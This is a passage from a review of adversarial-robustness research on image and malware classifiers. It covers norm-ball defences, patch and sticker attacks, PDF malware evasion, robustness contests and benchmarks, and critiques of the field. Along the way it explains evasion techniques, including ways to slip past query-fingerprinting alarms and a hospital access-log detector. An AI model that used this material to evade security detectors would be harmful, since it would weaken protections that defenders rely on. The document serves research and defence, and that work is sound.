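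Norm-based defences gave limited protection. Against the glasses, the best L-infinity-trained network stayed below 40% accuracy under strong attacks, and its accuracy on unaltered faces fell below 70%. Randomised smoothing scored below 20% even under fairly weak attacks. On stop signs, most L-infinity-trained networks were little or no better than an undefended one, and the best stayed below 50% accuracy. Smoothing reached slightly over 60%.

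Training had given these defences some robustness. One smoothed face recogniser, for example, kept 83% accuracy under the largest L2 attack tested. Wu and colleagues conclude that the norm ball was a poor match for the attacks that the defences failed to stop.

Glasses and stickers both cover part of an object, so the researchers then trained on a different set of changes, in which a simulated attacker could place one rectangle anywhere in the image and fill it with strong noise. To find a damaging example, they slid a grey rectangle across the image, kept it where the loss was highest, and optimised the pattern inside it by projected gradient descent. A faster version tries only a few promising positions.

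A network trained on these rectangles classified over 90% of the attacked stop signs correctly, or about 85% with the faster search. It recognised every unaltered stop sign and about 95% of traffic signs overall. The same approach did much better than norm-based training against the glasses and against patches covering up to 20% of a face picture.

None of the frames or stickers was a rectangle of the kind used in training, so robustness to a well-chosen set of changes carried over to attacks outside that set. But all the attacks cover part of the picture, which is what the rectangles were meant to capture. The researchers also simulated the attacks digitally, which makes them harder to withstand than most physical attacks.

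### Changes to features and changes to files

Norm-based training did better against PDF malware. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* hardens four versions of malware detectors in two ways. Both add successful evasions to the training data, retrain the detector and repeat. One finds evasions by altering the detector's list of measurements directly, with a penalty that grows with the L2 length of the change. The other uses EvadeML, a program that inserts, deletes and swaps parts of a real PDF and runs each result in a sandbox to check that it still does its damage.

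They then ran EvadeML on 100 other malicious files. The table gives the share that the detector still caught. SL2013 and Hidost examine a file's structure, while the two PDFRate versions examine its content and metadata.

| Detector | No hardening | Trained on feature changes | Trained on working files |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 62% | 96% |
| Hidost | 2% | 70% | 98% |
| PDFRate, numerical features | 2% | 100% | 96% |
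| PDFRate, yes-or-no features | 100% | 100% | no retraining needed |

Training on feature changes helped wherever there was room for improvement. It worked as well as training on working files for the content-based detector, but much worse for the two structure-based ones. It also reduced detection of ordinary malware when the researchers set a strict limit on false alarms. Such a limit matters because most PDFs people receive are harmless.

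The weak results came from simulated attacks that would have broken the malware. For SL2013, the researchers identified 8 of the 6,087 features as conserved, such as the path to a script that runs when the file opens. When they repeated the training without letting the simulated attacker change conserved features, the detection rate rose from 62% to 87% for SL2013 and from 70% to 100% for Hidost. This closed most of the gap without adding any altered files to the training data.

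Training on working files produced the most specialised defence, though it looks like the most realistic one. MalGAN, an attack that only adds features, succeeded every time against most of the detectors hardened with EvadeML. The detectors trained on feature changes with the conserved features held fixed caught every attempt. MalGAN didn't produce actual PDFs, though adding the corresponding objects to a file should be possible. An abstract set of changes can therefore protect against more attacks than a realistic one, if it covers more of what attackers might do.

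### The enumeration problem

In all of these methods, the defender has to choose the changes before the attacker does. Training covers $S_1 \cup \dots \cup S_n$, and the attacker can look for errors in the part of the action space $A(x)$ outside this set. A defender can list only the changes that somebody has already thought of. Jacobsen and colleagues make a similar point about research as a whole when they write that adversarial examples cover a series of model limitations, some of which may still be undiscovered.

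Training against several kinds of change can leave out their combinations. Tramèr and Boneh attacked their worst-case networks with mixtures of two changes used in training. The attacker uses a share $\beta$ of the permitted rotation and shift and a share $1 - \beta$ of the permitted noise. With $\beta$ at one half, the attacker can rotate a CIFAR-10 image by up to 15 degrees and change each pixel by up to 2/255.

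| Images | Changes in training | Accuracy, one change at a time | Accuracy, mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L-infinity, rotation and shift | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, rotation and shift | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity and L1 | 61.1% | 58.0% |

Mixing the two norms made the attack only slightly stronger, and Tramèr and Boneh prove that it doesn't help at all against a linear classifier. The effects of two pixel changes on a linear score add up, so half of one plus half of the other can't change the score more than the stronger of the two at full strength. The effects of rotations don't add up this way, so combining a rotation with a pixel change could make a stronger attack.

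The defender could add mixtures to the list, but the list would grow quickly. With 21 kinds of change, there are 210 pairs and more than two million combinations, without counting the different strengths each change can have. Worst-case training takes more compute with every entry added.

A defender also doesn't need to list every attack separately. Training with rectangles protected against glasses and stickers, and the conserved features protected against an attack that hadn't appeared in training. In both cases the researchers described a limit on the attacker rather than specific attacks. This works as long as the limit actually constrains the attacker. Another attack on the PDF detectors got past some that relied only on conserved features by placing scripts in locations that the structure-based detectors didn't measure.

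Defenders can look for such gaps by testing a model on attacks that they kept out of its training. But these tests, like the training, cover only changes that somebody has thought of.

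## Tests that do without a norm ball

Paying strangers to search is one way to find changes that a defender hasn't thought of. Brown and colleagues built their contest around this idea, and its organisers announced it in September 2018 in Google Research's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*. Defenders would publish classifiers, attackers could submit any picture, and people would decide what each picture showed.

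### The bird-or-bicycle contest

The classifier has to say whether a picture shows a bird or a bicycle, and it may decline to answer. Let $f(x)$ be its answer and $h(x)$ the verdict of the human judges. An attacker breaks the defence with a single picture $x$ for which

$$h(x) \in \{\text{bird}, \text{bicycle}\}, \qquad f(x) \neq \text{abstain}, \qquad f(x) \neq h(x) .$$

This condition involves no original image and no distance. Brown and colleagues chose the task because people can label any picture reliably and modern networks can already classify every ordinary test picture correctly. They also wanted a task too hard for hand-written code, since they were interested in the security of machine learning.

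A picture counts only if at least three people judge it and all of them answer "definitely yes" for one object and "definitely no" for the other. The object has to take up at least half of the picture, with no part hidden or cut off. It has to be real, so a toy bird doesn't count, although a photorealistic rendering does. These rules prevent arguments about labels, but they exclude some attacks that work in practice. A bicycle with a large sticker across it would probably fail as partly hidden, even though nobody would take it for a bird.

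A model that always abstained would never make a mistake, so each defence also had to pass a test on a private set of ordinary pictures, where it could abstain on at most 20%. The proposal states the accuracy requirement in two ways, as 80% accuracy and as perfect accuracy on 80% of the pictures. Only the second clearly excludes a model that answers every time and gets 20% of the pictures wrong.

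A defence could abstain on any number of the attackers' pictures, which makes the contest easier than many real jobs. When a content filter abstains on a picture, a moderator still has to decide whether to publish it, and an attacker could overwhelm the moderators with such pictures.

Attackers would get the finished model, its code and the code that trained it. Each team could upload ten pictures a day, but this cap hardly limits the search, because a team can try millions of pictures on its own copy of the model and upload only the ones that work. The cap mainly limits the judges' workload. If 20 teams used their full allowance for 90 days, the judges would still have to give at least 54,000 verdicts.

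Half of the prize money would go to the first defence that survived for 90 days after the organisers offered a prize for breaking it, and the other half would go to attackers. The organisers planned to publish the attack pictures every week, and any new defence would have to withstand all the earlier pictures.

Brown and colleagues also estimated how much of the space of possible images the usual test covers. They took L-infinity balls of radius 16/255 around all 40,152 test images from a 2014 ImageNet competition. By their formula, the balls contain at most about one image in $10^{47354}$ (they print $10^{4494}$, apparently an error). This fraction is less informative than it looks, because nearly all the other images are static that no judge would call a bird or a bicycle.

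### The warm-up and what followed

The organisers began with a warm-up in which the attacks were fixed. One attack tried a grid of rotations and shifts, as Engstrom and colleagues had done. Another, SPSA, made changes within an L-infinity ball and estimated the gradient from how the model's scores responded to small random changes. The boundary attack used only the model's final answers and moved along the border between the two labels to look for a small L2 change.

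The table gives results that Brown and colleagues published in the contest's online repository. Each figure is the model's accuracy when it answers for 80% of the pictures.

| Entry | Date | Ordinary pictures | Rotations and shifts | SPSA | Boundary attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on the contest's extra pictures, no defence | October 2018 | 98.8% | 49.5% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Network trained on ImageNet, no defence | September 2018 | 100% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
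| Hongyang Zhang and Xin Li | January 2019 | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato | December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Qin and Uesato's perfect score is weak evidence about the open contest. Brown and colleagues had written a trivial defence that stopped both pixel attacks completely. It added a little random noise to the image and rounded the model's scores to 0 or 1. The noise kept moving the border between the labels, so the boundary attack could not follow that border, and the rounding left SPSA with no gradient to estimate. An attacker who knew about either trick could easily adapt. The organisers expected entries like this and cited them as a reason to hold the full contest.

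The open phase apparently never took place. According to a status note from April 2020, preserved in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, an entry in Ecosyste.ms' index of open-source software, the organisers were checking Qin and Uesato's entry and preparing to launch. A record from December 2025 gives 17 September 2020 as the date of the last change to Brown and colleagues' published code. There seems to be no announcement of a launch, a winner or a cancellation, and as far as the public record shows, no classifier has gone through the 90 days.

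### A competition on ImageNet

A later competition did run, with about a hundred teams and 3,007 submissions. Chen, Mao and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition*. Its rules differed from those of the bird-or-bicycle contest in almost every respect. The organisers supplied 5,000 pictures in each of three stages, and contestants had to alter them. Contestants could not see inside the models they attacked, and nobody entered a defence.

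In the first two stages, a program scored the altered pictures by multiplying three numbers: the share that fooled the models, a measure of how natural the pictures looked as a group, and a number that fell as the pictures differed more from the originals. The last number was based on LPIPS, a distance that compares how a neural network responds to two images. Chen and colleagues included this distance to stop contestants from submitting unrelated pictures found online, which would often have fooled the models. Their "unrestricted" attacker therefore had less freedom than the one in the bird-or-bicycle contest and could not use anything like the test set attack.

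Five annotators scored the final stage. They compared each successful picture with its original, decided by majority vote whether it still showed the same thing, and rated its quality. The winning team scored 2,210 points out of a possible 5,000. It reported an average quality of 2.85 out of 5, which implies that it fooled the models with about 78% of its pictures. The fourth-placed team fooled them with 95.48% but scored only 1,816 points, because its changes were more visible.

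Three of the top five teams, including the winner, kept their changes inside an L-infinity ball. The winner tried limits from 4/255 to 64/255 and used the smallest that seemed likely to work on each picture. The fourth-placed team allowed changes of up to 32/255, eight times the usual ImageNet budget. It had tried many other methods and settled on L-infinity noise because it got a higher machine score.

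This result shows that small changes remain a strong option for an attacker who has to preserve image quality and cannot see the model. It does not show that attackers with a free choice prefer to stay within a norm ball, because the scoring penalised visible changes at every stage. That put the contestants closer to the advertiser who wants an attractive picture than to the pirate whose viewers put up with anything.

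### Attacks held out of training

Gilmer and colleagues recommended an easier way to test defences against content-preserving changes, which is to train on some transformations and test on others. The reasoning is the same as for keeping test images out of the training set.

Kang, Sun and colleagues turned this idea into a benchmark in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019). Tom Brown, the lead author of the contest proposal, was one of them. They assumed that a defender would know about L-infinity and L2 attacks and tested on six others. One was an L1 attack, another, Elastic, warped the picture, and the other four were new. JPEG altered the picture in the compressed form that JPEG files use, Fog and Snow added fog or snow optimised to fool the model, and Gabor covered the picture with striped noise.

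Some attacks are harder to withstand than others, so Kang and colleagues compared each model $M$ with a specialist. For an attack $A$ at six strengths $\varepsilon_1, \dots, \varepsilon_6$, the score is

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_k, M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{ATA}(A, \varepsilon_k)} ,$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}$ is the model's accuracy under the attack and $\mathrm{ATA}$ is the best accuracy that adversarial training against that same attack achieved. If a specialist averages 60% and the model 30%, the model scores 50. The overall score, mUAR, is the mean over the six held-out attacks. The table shows results for networks trained on 100 ImageNet categories.

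| Training | Clean accuracy | Score against L-infinity | Score on held-out attacks (mUAR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L-infinity, budget of 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L-infinity, budget of 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, best budget | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| L-infinity and L2 together, best budgets | 68.4% | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Here, L2 training more than tripled the score on attacks absent from training, including warping and snow, although it did not help against fog. This result supports Mangal and colleagues' view of norm robustness as a foundation better than Engstrom and colleagues' rotation tests did.

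The same table also supports the critics. Raising the L-infinity budget from 4/255 to 32/255 improved the score against L-infinity attacks by 16 points but lowered the score on held-out attacks by more than 10. A researcher who measured only L-infinity robustness would have chosen the network that did worse against held-out attacks. AugMix, which trains on mixtures of ordinary image edits, raised a similar network's score from 13.2 to 23.2 without any adversarial training or loss of clean accuracy.

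In 2023, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark under the same title. They wrote 18 new attacks and adapted an older one, then chose eight as the core test and left the other eleven for tuning defences. The core attacks are JPEG, Elastic, Snow, Gabor and four others. Wood lays concentric rings over the picture, Kaleidoscope covers it with coloured polygons, Glitch shifts the colours in horizontal bars, and Pixel makes parts of it blocky. The new score, UA2, is the average accuracy over the eight attacks.

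The table shows some of the results. The last column gives each model's accuracy under its worst attack. ConvNeXt-V2 and DINOv2 are large modern networks trained without adversarial examples.

| Model | Clean accuracy | L-infinity, 4/255 | Average over eight attacks (UA2) | Worst of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, trained on L-infinity | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
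| ResNet-50, trained on L2 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 0.3% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 0.0% |
| ViT-base, trained on L-infinity | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% | 8.1% |
| DINOv2 | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% | 14.2% |

(For DINOv2, the paper gives the L-infinity accuracy as 15.3% in one place and 27.7% in another.)

Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that Lp robustness is not necessary for robustness to unforeseen attacks, since ConvNeXt-V2 has no Lp robustness and yet beats both norm-trained ResNets on average across eight such attacks. But its accuracy under one of them, the JPEG attack, is 0%, so an attacker who tried all eight would always succeed. Even DINOv2 could withstand such an attacker on at most 14.2% of images. The results show that models can rank differently by norm robustness than by average robustness to other attacks. But none of the models is secure, so the results don't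 include an example of security without norm robustness.

The benchmark also still uses norm balls, but applies them to an attack's settings instead of to the pixels. Each attack turns a picture $x$ and a list of settings $\delta$ into an altered picture $A(x, \delta)$, subject to $\|\delta\|_p \leq \varepsilon$. In the Snow attack, for example, the settings are the brightness of the individual snowflakes. Mangal and colleagues proposed something similar for angles of rotation. Bounding the settings lets a computer generate attacks without asking anyone for a label, although the researchers did check with people that the medium strength preserves a picture's meaning.

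### Distances learned from networks

Another approach keeps the ball but measures distance in a way that agrees better with human eyesight. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, would ideally use the true perceptual distance, meaning how different two images look to people. Nobody can compute that, so they substitute LPIPS. The image goes through a neural network, and $\phi(x)$ is the list of all the network's intermediate values, rescaled so that no layer dominates. The distance between two images is then

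$$d(x_1, x_2) = \|\phi(x_1) - \phi(x_2)\|_2 ,$$

and under their neural perceptual threat model the attacker may submit any $\tilde{x}$ with $d(x, \tilde{x}) \leq \varepsilon$. This is an L2 ball again, drawn around the network's response to the image instead of around its pixels.

To check the distance, the researchers showed people two pictures in succession, each for one second, and asked whether they were the same. They collected about 1,000 answers for each of seven attacks at each of three strengths. When AlexNet, an early image network, supplied the intermediate values, the average distance for an attack correlated at 0.94 with the share of people who noticed a difference. Even an untrained network with random coefficients gave a distance that matched people's answers better than the L2 distance between pixels did.

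Laidlaw and colleagues then used the perceptual ball in adversarial training. The table gives results on 100 ImageNet categories. The union accuracy covers five attacks that perceptual training did not use: L-infinity, L2, JPEG, a warping attack and one that changes colours. The last column gives results for Laidlaw and colleagues' own strongest attack on the perceptual ball.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Union of five attacks | Perceptual attack |
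|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity | 81.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| L2 | 75.3% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| Perceptual | 72.6% | 32.5% | 2.4% |

Perceptual training more than doubled the best union accuracy but lowered clean accuracy by 16.5 points. On CIFAR-10 it also beat a network trained specifically on the warping attack, with 64.5% accuracy against that attack compared with 53.9%. The advantage was smaller on attacks that other researchers had chosen. When Kaufmann and colleagues ran their eight attacks on a subset of ImageNet, perceptual training averaged 26.2%, compared with 22.6% for the best norm-trained network.

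The perceptual ball improves the measurement but keeps much of the original premise. It is meant to contain changes that people cannot see, so it describes a kind of attacker of which Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling example. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that visible patches lie outside it. So do the borders, overlays and blurred logos that real attackers use.

Projected Displacement, a threat model presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2025, depends more on the task than on what people notice. It weights a change by how well it lines up with directions that would alter the correct label. As a simple illustration, let $u$ be a direction of length 1 that leads from a picture of a 3 towards a picture of an 8, and give a change $\delta$ the weight $\delta \cdot u$. A change of length 10 at right angles to $u$ then has weight 0, and a change of length 4 along $u$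 has weight 4, even though the first change is larger in the L2 norm.

A measure of this kind could in principle separate the harmless change to the strawberry photograph from the slightly shorter one that removes the tennis ball. But if the list of directions is missing one that changes the label, the measure will classify a harmful change as harmless. Compiling a complete list is close to knowing the correct label of every nearby picture.

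### Attacks on the distance itself

The standing objection to LPIPS is that it relies on a neural network, and attackers can fool neural networks. One of the attacks by Laidlaw and colleagues shows how this could happen. Let $J$ be the matrix that records how strongly each intermediate value responds to each pixel, and $g$ the direction that raises the classifier's loss fastest. For a small step that may cost only a fixed amount of perceptual distance, the most damaging choice is

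$$\delta^{*} \propto (J^{\top} J)^{-1} g .$$

The inverse gives the most weight to directions that barely change the distance. Suppose the intermediate values respond ten times as strongly to one direction as to another, and both raise the classifier's loss equally. The attack then moves 100 times as far in the second direction. This works as intended if people are also insensitive to that direction, but if they aren't, the picture can change visibly while its measured distance stays small.

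Laidlaw and colleagues partly answer this, because their tests with people included pictures from their two perceptual attacks. These attacks were the strongest at a given level of visibility, so exploiting the perceptual distance did not simply produce conspicuous pictures. But the attacks were designed to fool the classifier. An attacker could instead search for pictures that look as different as possible from the originals while keeping the perceptual distance small, and a correlation between averages does not rule such pictures out.

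People may exploit a learned distance when they have a reason to, as happened in the ImageNet competition. The third-placed team described by Chen and colleagues included LPIPS in the formula that its attack optimised. A low LPIPS distance was therefore partly a result of the search and no longer an independent check on the pictures. The organisers still had human judges for the final stage, but a fully automatic test would not.

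### Realism, labour and repeatability

The tests differ mainly in who or what decides that an attack is fair.

| Test | Realism | Human judging | Repeatability | Easiest way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird-or-bicycle contest | Any clear picture, full access, but a toy task | At least three people per picture | Low, since it depends on who takes part | Abstain on anything unusual |
| ImageNet competition | Altered pictures only, models hidden | Five people per picture in the final | High for the machine score, lower for the ratings | Optimise the machine score |
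| Held-out attacks | Varied but fixed list | Once, to check the attacks | High | Train or tune on the published attacks |
| Perceptual ball | Mostly changes that are hard to see | Once, to check the distance | High | Exploit changes that the distance misses |

Human judgement is the only check in the table that works for a picture nobody anticipated, but it doesn't scale. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images for 100 rounds produces five million attacked pictures, too many to label by hand. Human judges can therefore score a finished model but can't label the pictures needed to train it. A distance or a list of transformations can be used for both scoring and training, which also makes it easy to overfit.

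Held-out benchmarks depend partly on researchers' good faith. Kang and colleagues advise against training on their six attacks, but the code is public, and a researcher who only picks the best of twenty defences by benchmark score has already used the test for tuning. The contest had a better safeguard, since attackers would have adapted to each new defence. It also required every new entry to withstand all earlier attack pictures, which would have built up a repeatable test with human labels. Chen and colleagues similarly planned to collect their winning algorithms into a benchmark, but once published, those attacks would also be available for training.

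## Whether norm-ball research is misdirected

A measure can be a poor guide to security and still be worth studying. To show that research on norm balls is misdirected, critics have to look at how researchers spend their time and what they claim for their results. Gilmer and colleagues complain that defence papers claim to improve security without describing a plausible attacker, that they compete on a score that is very hard to measure, and that the methods that raise the score don't help against other attacks. Researchers could fix an unsupported security claim by rewriting an introduction, and a poor test by testing more carefully, but if their methods don't transfer, they may need a different research problem.

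### Security claims without an attacker

Gilmer and colleagues quote one paper that describes small harmful changes as a "major security concern in real-world applications of DNNs" (deep neural networks) and another that describes them as "a great security danger". Well over fifty papers followed the standard rules, but they only occasionally mentioned a real system and almost never discussed one at length. Gilmer and colleagues knew of no applied work that followed these rules, modelled the threats to a real system and tried to secure it.

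This complaint is about what papers claim, so a paper can deserve it and still contain good work. Interest in small changes began outside security, when Szegedy and his co-authors reported them as a surprising fact about neural networks. Many of the papers that followed made no security claim and didn't report robust accuracy. Carlini's 2021 slides, *Adversarial attacks that matter*, describe two parallel lines of work from 2013 onwards, one about how well models generalise and the other about security. Many later defence papers studied a problem from the first line but gave security as their motivation.

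Catherine Olsson separated the two motives in *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models* (2019). An unsolved research problem is something nobody knows how to make a model do, while a threat model describes somebody who might cause harm. She thought machine learning experts were usually aware of the difference and that journalists and policymakers often missed it. The quotations Gilmer and colleagues collected suggest that experts also failed to keep the two separate, at least in print. One reader of her post wondered whether researchers privately regard small changes as a research problem but present them as a real-world threat to get their papers accepted. If so, more candid introductions would change little about the research.

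The same complaint applies to certificates. Cullen and colleagues argue that research on certified robustness isn't aligned with making models secure, because it mostly tries to improve average figures on standard datasets. A user told that an image has a certified radius of 2 still doesn't know what that means for the task. There might be no other ordinary image within that distance, or the whole dataset might lie inside it. Users also need to know what computing resources a method requires. Randomised smoothing runs the model many times, though the runs can be done in parallel on separate machines. Layer-by-layer methods usually need only one pass but use a lot of memory. Cullen and colleagues found few comparisons of these requirements between the main families of methods.

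They consider the objection that certificates are still a tool for technical users, so researchers aren't responsible for what the public expects. They reply that technical users also have to understand the limits, and that their less technical colleagues may overestimate a "guarantee" when nobody explains it.

Their own paper shows how easily the original critique gets lost. They call the size of a norm ball "a reliable proxy" for how easily people could detect a change, and cite Gilmer and colleagues in support. Gilmer and colleagues say the opposite, that Lp norms are a poor proxy for what people see. (Cullen and colleagues do add later that the link breaks down for rotations and shifts.)

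### A score that is hard to measure

By mid-2018, three papers, all co-written by Carlini and David Wagner, had shown that a combined 18 defences were weaker than their designers had reported. Many defences had failed because they stopped the attack algorithm from computing a useful gradient, for example by rounding values inside the model, but did not remove the model's errors. A slightly different algorithm could then find those errors.

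Gilmer and colleagues describe a warning sign that they call hardness inversion, in which a defence appears to do better against a stronger attacker. If one attacker can make every change in a set $S$, and another can make every change in a larger set $T$, then the true robust accuracies must satisfy

$$S \subseteq T \;\Longrightarrow\; \mathrm{Acc}_T \leq \mathrm{Acc}_S .$$

An attacker who knows more about a model should also do at least as well as one who knows less. Suppose a paper reports 60% accuracy against an attacker who can only query the model and 70% against one who knows everything about it. The better-informed attacker could copy the other's method, so the true accuracy against either is at most 60%, and the attack behind the 70% must have missed inputs that fool the model. A paper whose results are in the expected order can still overstate robustness, because all of its attacks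 may have been weak.

Gilmer and colleagues don't expect a complete solution, because computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard. This means that no known method is fast for every network. In a common kind of network, each unit is either on or off for a given input. With 300 such units, there are up to $2^{300}$, or about $10^{90}$, combinations of on and off, and an exact method may have to rule out many of them.

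They find it "disquieting" that a whole literature relies on a score that later papers so often correct, and they consider tests on held-out random transformations more reliable. With 10,000 test images, such a test has a margin of error of about one percentage point, and it doesn't depend on a search that can get stuck. But it measures average performance rather than the worst case. Engstrom and colleagues found that a network can classify most images correctly after one random rotation and shift, but almost none when the attacker picks the worst one.

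NP-hardness doesn't explain all of the false claims. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) points out that later researchers often broke defences with standard attacks that already existed when the defences came out. It blames researchers for pursuing better benchmark numbers without testing rigorously enough. The difficulty of measuring robustness made that mistake easier to make, but the designers of those defences could have run the existing attacks themselves.

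Measurement has also improved, at least for the best-known models. In 2018, a stronger attack reduced the robust accuracy of adversarial logit pairing to almost zero. In the 2026 CIFAR-10 ranking, the specialised attack on the second-placed model lowered its score by only about two points. The complaint is therefore much weaker for leading models now than it was when Gilmer and colleagues made it, though it may still apply to less scrutinised work. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that many evaluations of defences still lack rigour.

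### Progress that does not transfer

Researchers could justify measuring robustness inside the norm ball if better scores there carried over to other attacks. Gilmer and colleagues compare adversarial examples in general to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people make it a target. A defender who trains on the norm ball and reports accuracy inside it risks the same problem.

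In 2018, critics had only thin evidence that Lp robustness fails to transfer to other kinds of input changes, since it came mainly from attacks on one MNIST network. Later results are mixed. Norm-based training has helped against blur, noise and some attacks not used in training, but hardly at all against rotations or heavily disguised pictures.

These results concern trained models, but methods can also transfer. Wu and colleagues used projected gradient descent when training their networks to resist stickers and patterned glasses. Testing whether norm-robust models resist other attacks would not reveal this benefit. It is hard to say how much credit norm-ball research deserves, since people working on stickers might have developed similar algorithms anyway.

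### Whether better work was displaced

None of these complaints shows that norm-ball research made security worse off. For that, researchers would have to have done something more useful if they hadn't studied norm balls. Let $v_n$ be the average contribution of a norm-ball paper to security, including methods that others reuse, and $v_r$ the average contribution of a paper on a realistic threat. Suppose that, without norm balls, a share $d$ of the same effort would have gone to realistic threats and the rest to subjects with no bearing on security. Norm-ball research then cost security something only if

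$$d\,v_r > v_n .$$

Suppose a paper on a realistic threat contributes five times as much to security as a norm-ball paper. If half of the effort spent on norm balls would otherwise have gone to realistic threats, and the rest to work that adds nothing to security, the alternative would have contributed two and a half times as much as the norm-ball research. If only a tenth would have gone to realistic threats, the alternative would have contributed half as much, and security gained from the interest in norm balls even though each paper contributed less than one on a realistic threat would have.

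Critics have offered good reasons to think that $v_n$ is small, but hardly any evidence about $d$. The count of more than fifty papers shows that many people worked on one problem, and Apruzzese and colleagues' review shows a similar concentration on images, but neither shows what the researchers would otherwise have done. Gilmer and colleagues say that the norm-ball literature mostly developed without close connections to earlier work on spam, malware and intrusion detection. This suggests that $d$ may have been fairly low, because many of the researchers may have come from general machine learning and would otherwise have kept working there.

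Better evidence would compare what happened with a plausible alternative. A study could trace what researchers worked on before and after their norm-ball research. Conference records could show whether reviewers rejected careful papers on realistic threats more often than equally careful papers on norm balls. If a funder stopped supporting norm-ball work, a study could check whether the same researchers moved to real systems and whether those systems became harder to attack. None of the critiques discussed here includes such a study.

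In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues come closest to describing how displacement might happen. They argue that researchers give attackers too much access and confine defenders to the model. In a typical paper, an attacker can study the model or query it without limit and without being noticed. A defence that spots suspicious queries or blocks an account doesn't count, because the test isolates the model from the rest of the system. All 31 defences against evasion in IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library for testing AI security, either filter inputs or make the model more accurate under attack.

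Gilmer and colleagues think the norm ball is too small and so allows attackers too few inputs, while Eykholt and colleagues think researchers assume attackers have too much access to the model. Both can be right, because someone uploading a pirated video may be free to put a large border around it but be unable to compute a gradient.

Their main example, an attack described in a 2023 paper on a hospital's system for detecting improper access to patient records, does not involve norm balls. A doctor or nurse who wants to look at a forbidden record makes a series of other requests that hide it from the detector. The attacker is assumed to know the whole model and some or all of the access log. With the full log, 77% of the forbidden requests and all of the covering requests escaped detection. With only part of the log, 70% and 25% did.

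Eykholt and colleagues calculate that 30% of an average week's log is 24,749 requests. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would observe about 140 requests, at one per patient, and have to infer the rest. The doctor could observe more, since caring for one patient may involve many requests and the doctor could also watch colleagues, but the gap is still very large. Anyone in the hospital's IT department with enough access to carry out the attack could probably bypass the detector.

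They also tested how well a simple alarm works. Attack algorithms submit a series of nearly identical images, so a program called Blacklight turns each query into a fingerprint and raises an alarm if the fingerprint closely matches one from the last 50 queries. The table shows in how many of 100 trials on CIFAR-10 the attacker found an error before the alarm went off. Without the alarm, every attack eventually succeeded.

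| Attack | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent, with full access to the model | 41 | 7 |
| Square Attack, which only queries the model | 24 | 13 |

Adversarial training made the alarm more effective because the attacker needed more queries. Without the alarm, projected gradient descent needed an average of 6.7 queries against the ordinary network and 20.8 against the adversarially trained one. A norm-robust model is therefore more useful to a designer who adds an alarm. The benefit also seems to extend beyond the norm ball. The trained network kept 51.59% accuracy in a standard test with the same perturbation budget, so an attack that succeeds every time has probably left the ball.

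Eykholt and colleagues acknowledge that the alarm has limits. When the attacker inserted 35 rounds of harmless queries between attack rounds, projected gradient descent beat the trained network in 25 trials instead of 7, and they report that longer gaps let the attacker win almost every time. An attacker could also evade the alarm by spreading queries among several accounts, unless the alarm compares queries across all users. Such comparisons produced no false alarms in tests on 10,000 small photographs, 117,577 pictures of landmarks and 4,890 voice commands. An attacker could also train a stand-in model on ordinary queries and attack that model privately, which this alarm would not detect.

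As evidence that the field undervalues defences, Eykholt and colleagues count 21 attack papers and 4 defence papers on evasion at two leading security conferences in 2023. They suggest that early failures of defences made reviewers too suspicious. They describe two defence papers that a machine learning conference rejected in 2020 after reviewers raised doubts about possible attacks without presenting one. One of the two proposed a defence against changes measured in three Lp norms, so the same suspicion can lead reviewers to reject norm-ball papers too.

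The count can't show bias unless we know how many papers of each kind researchers submitted. If they submitted 63 attack papers and 12 defence papers, the conferences accepted a third of each. If they submitted 40 defence papers instead of 12, the conferences accepted only a tenth of them. Even a clear bias against defences wouldn't show that norm-ball research was crowding out work on realistic threats.

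### The toy problem as basic research

The norm ball was meant to be a toy problem, a simplified task that researchers study to learn about a harder one. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy chose it because they expected evaluation to be easy, and they hoped the solution would generalise. Gilmer and colleagues concede that by 2018 neither expectation had held up.

Gilmer and colleagues credit the toy problem with encouraging research. Clear, numerical rules let people compare their results and build on one another's work, which partly explains why so many papers used them. A footnote gives Goodfellow's own view that studying small changes can still be "a useful form of basic research" with possible later implications for security, provided that it reveals something fundamental about the techniques, weaknesses or progress of deep networks. A paper that raises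 robust accuracy by half a point with a larger network may not meet that condition.

His co-authors accept much of this, and the paper calls it appealing to present work on small changes as a contribution to machine learning rather than to security.

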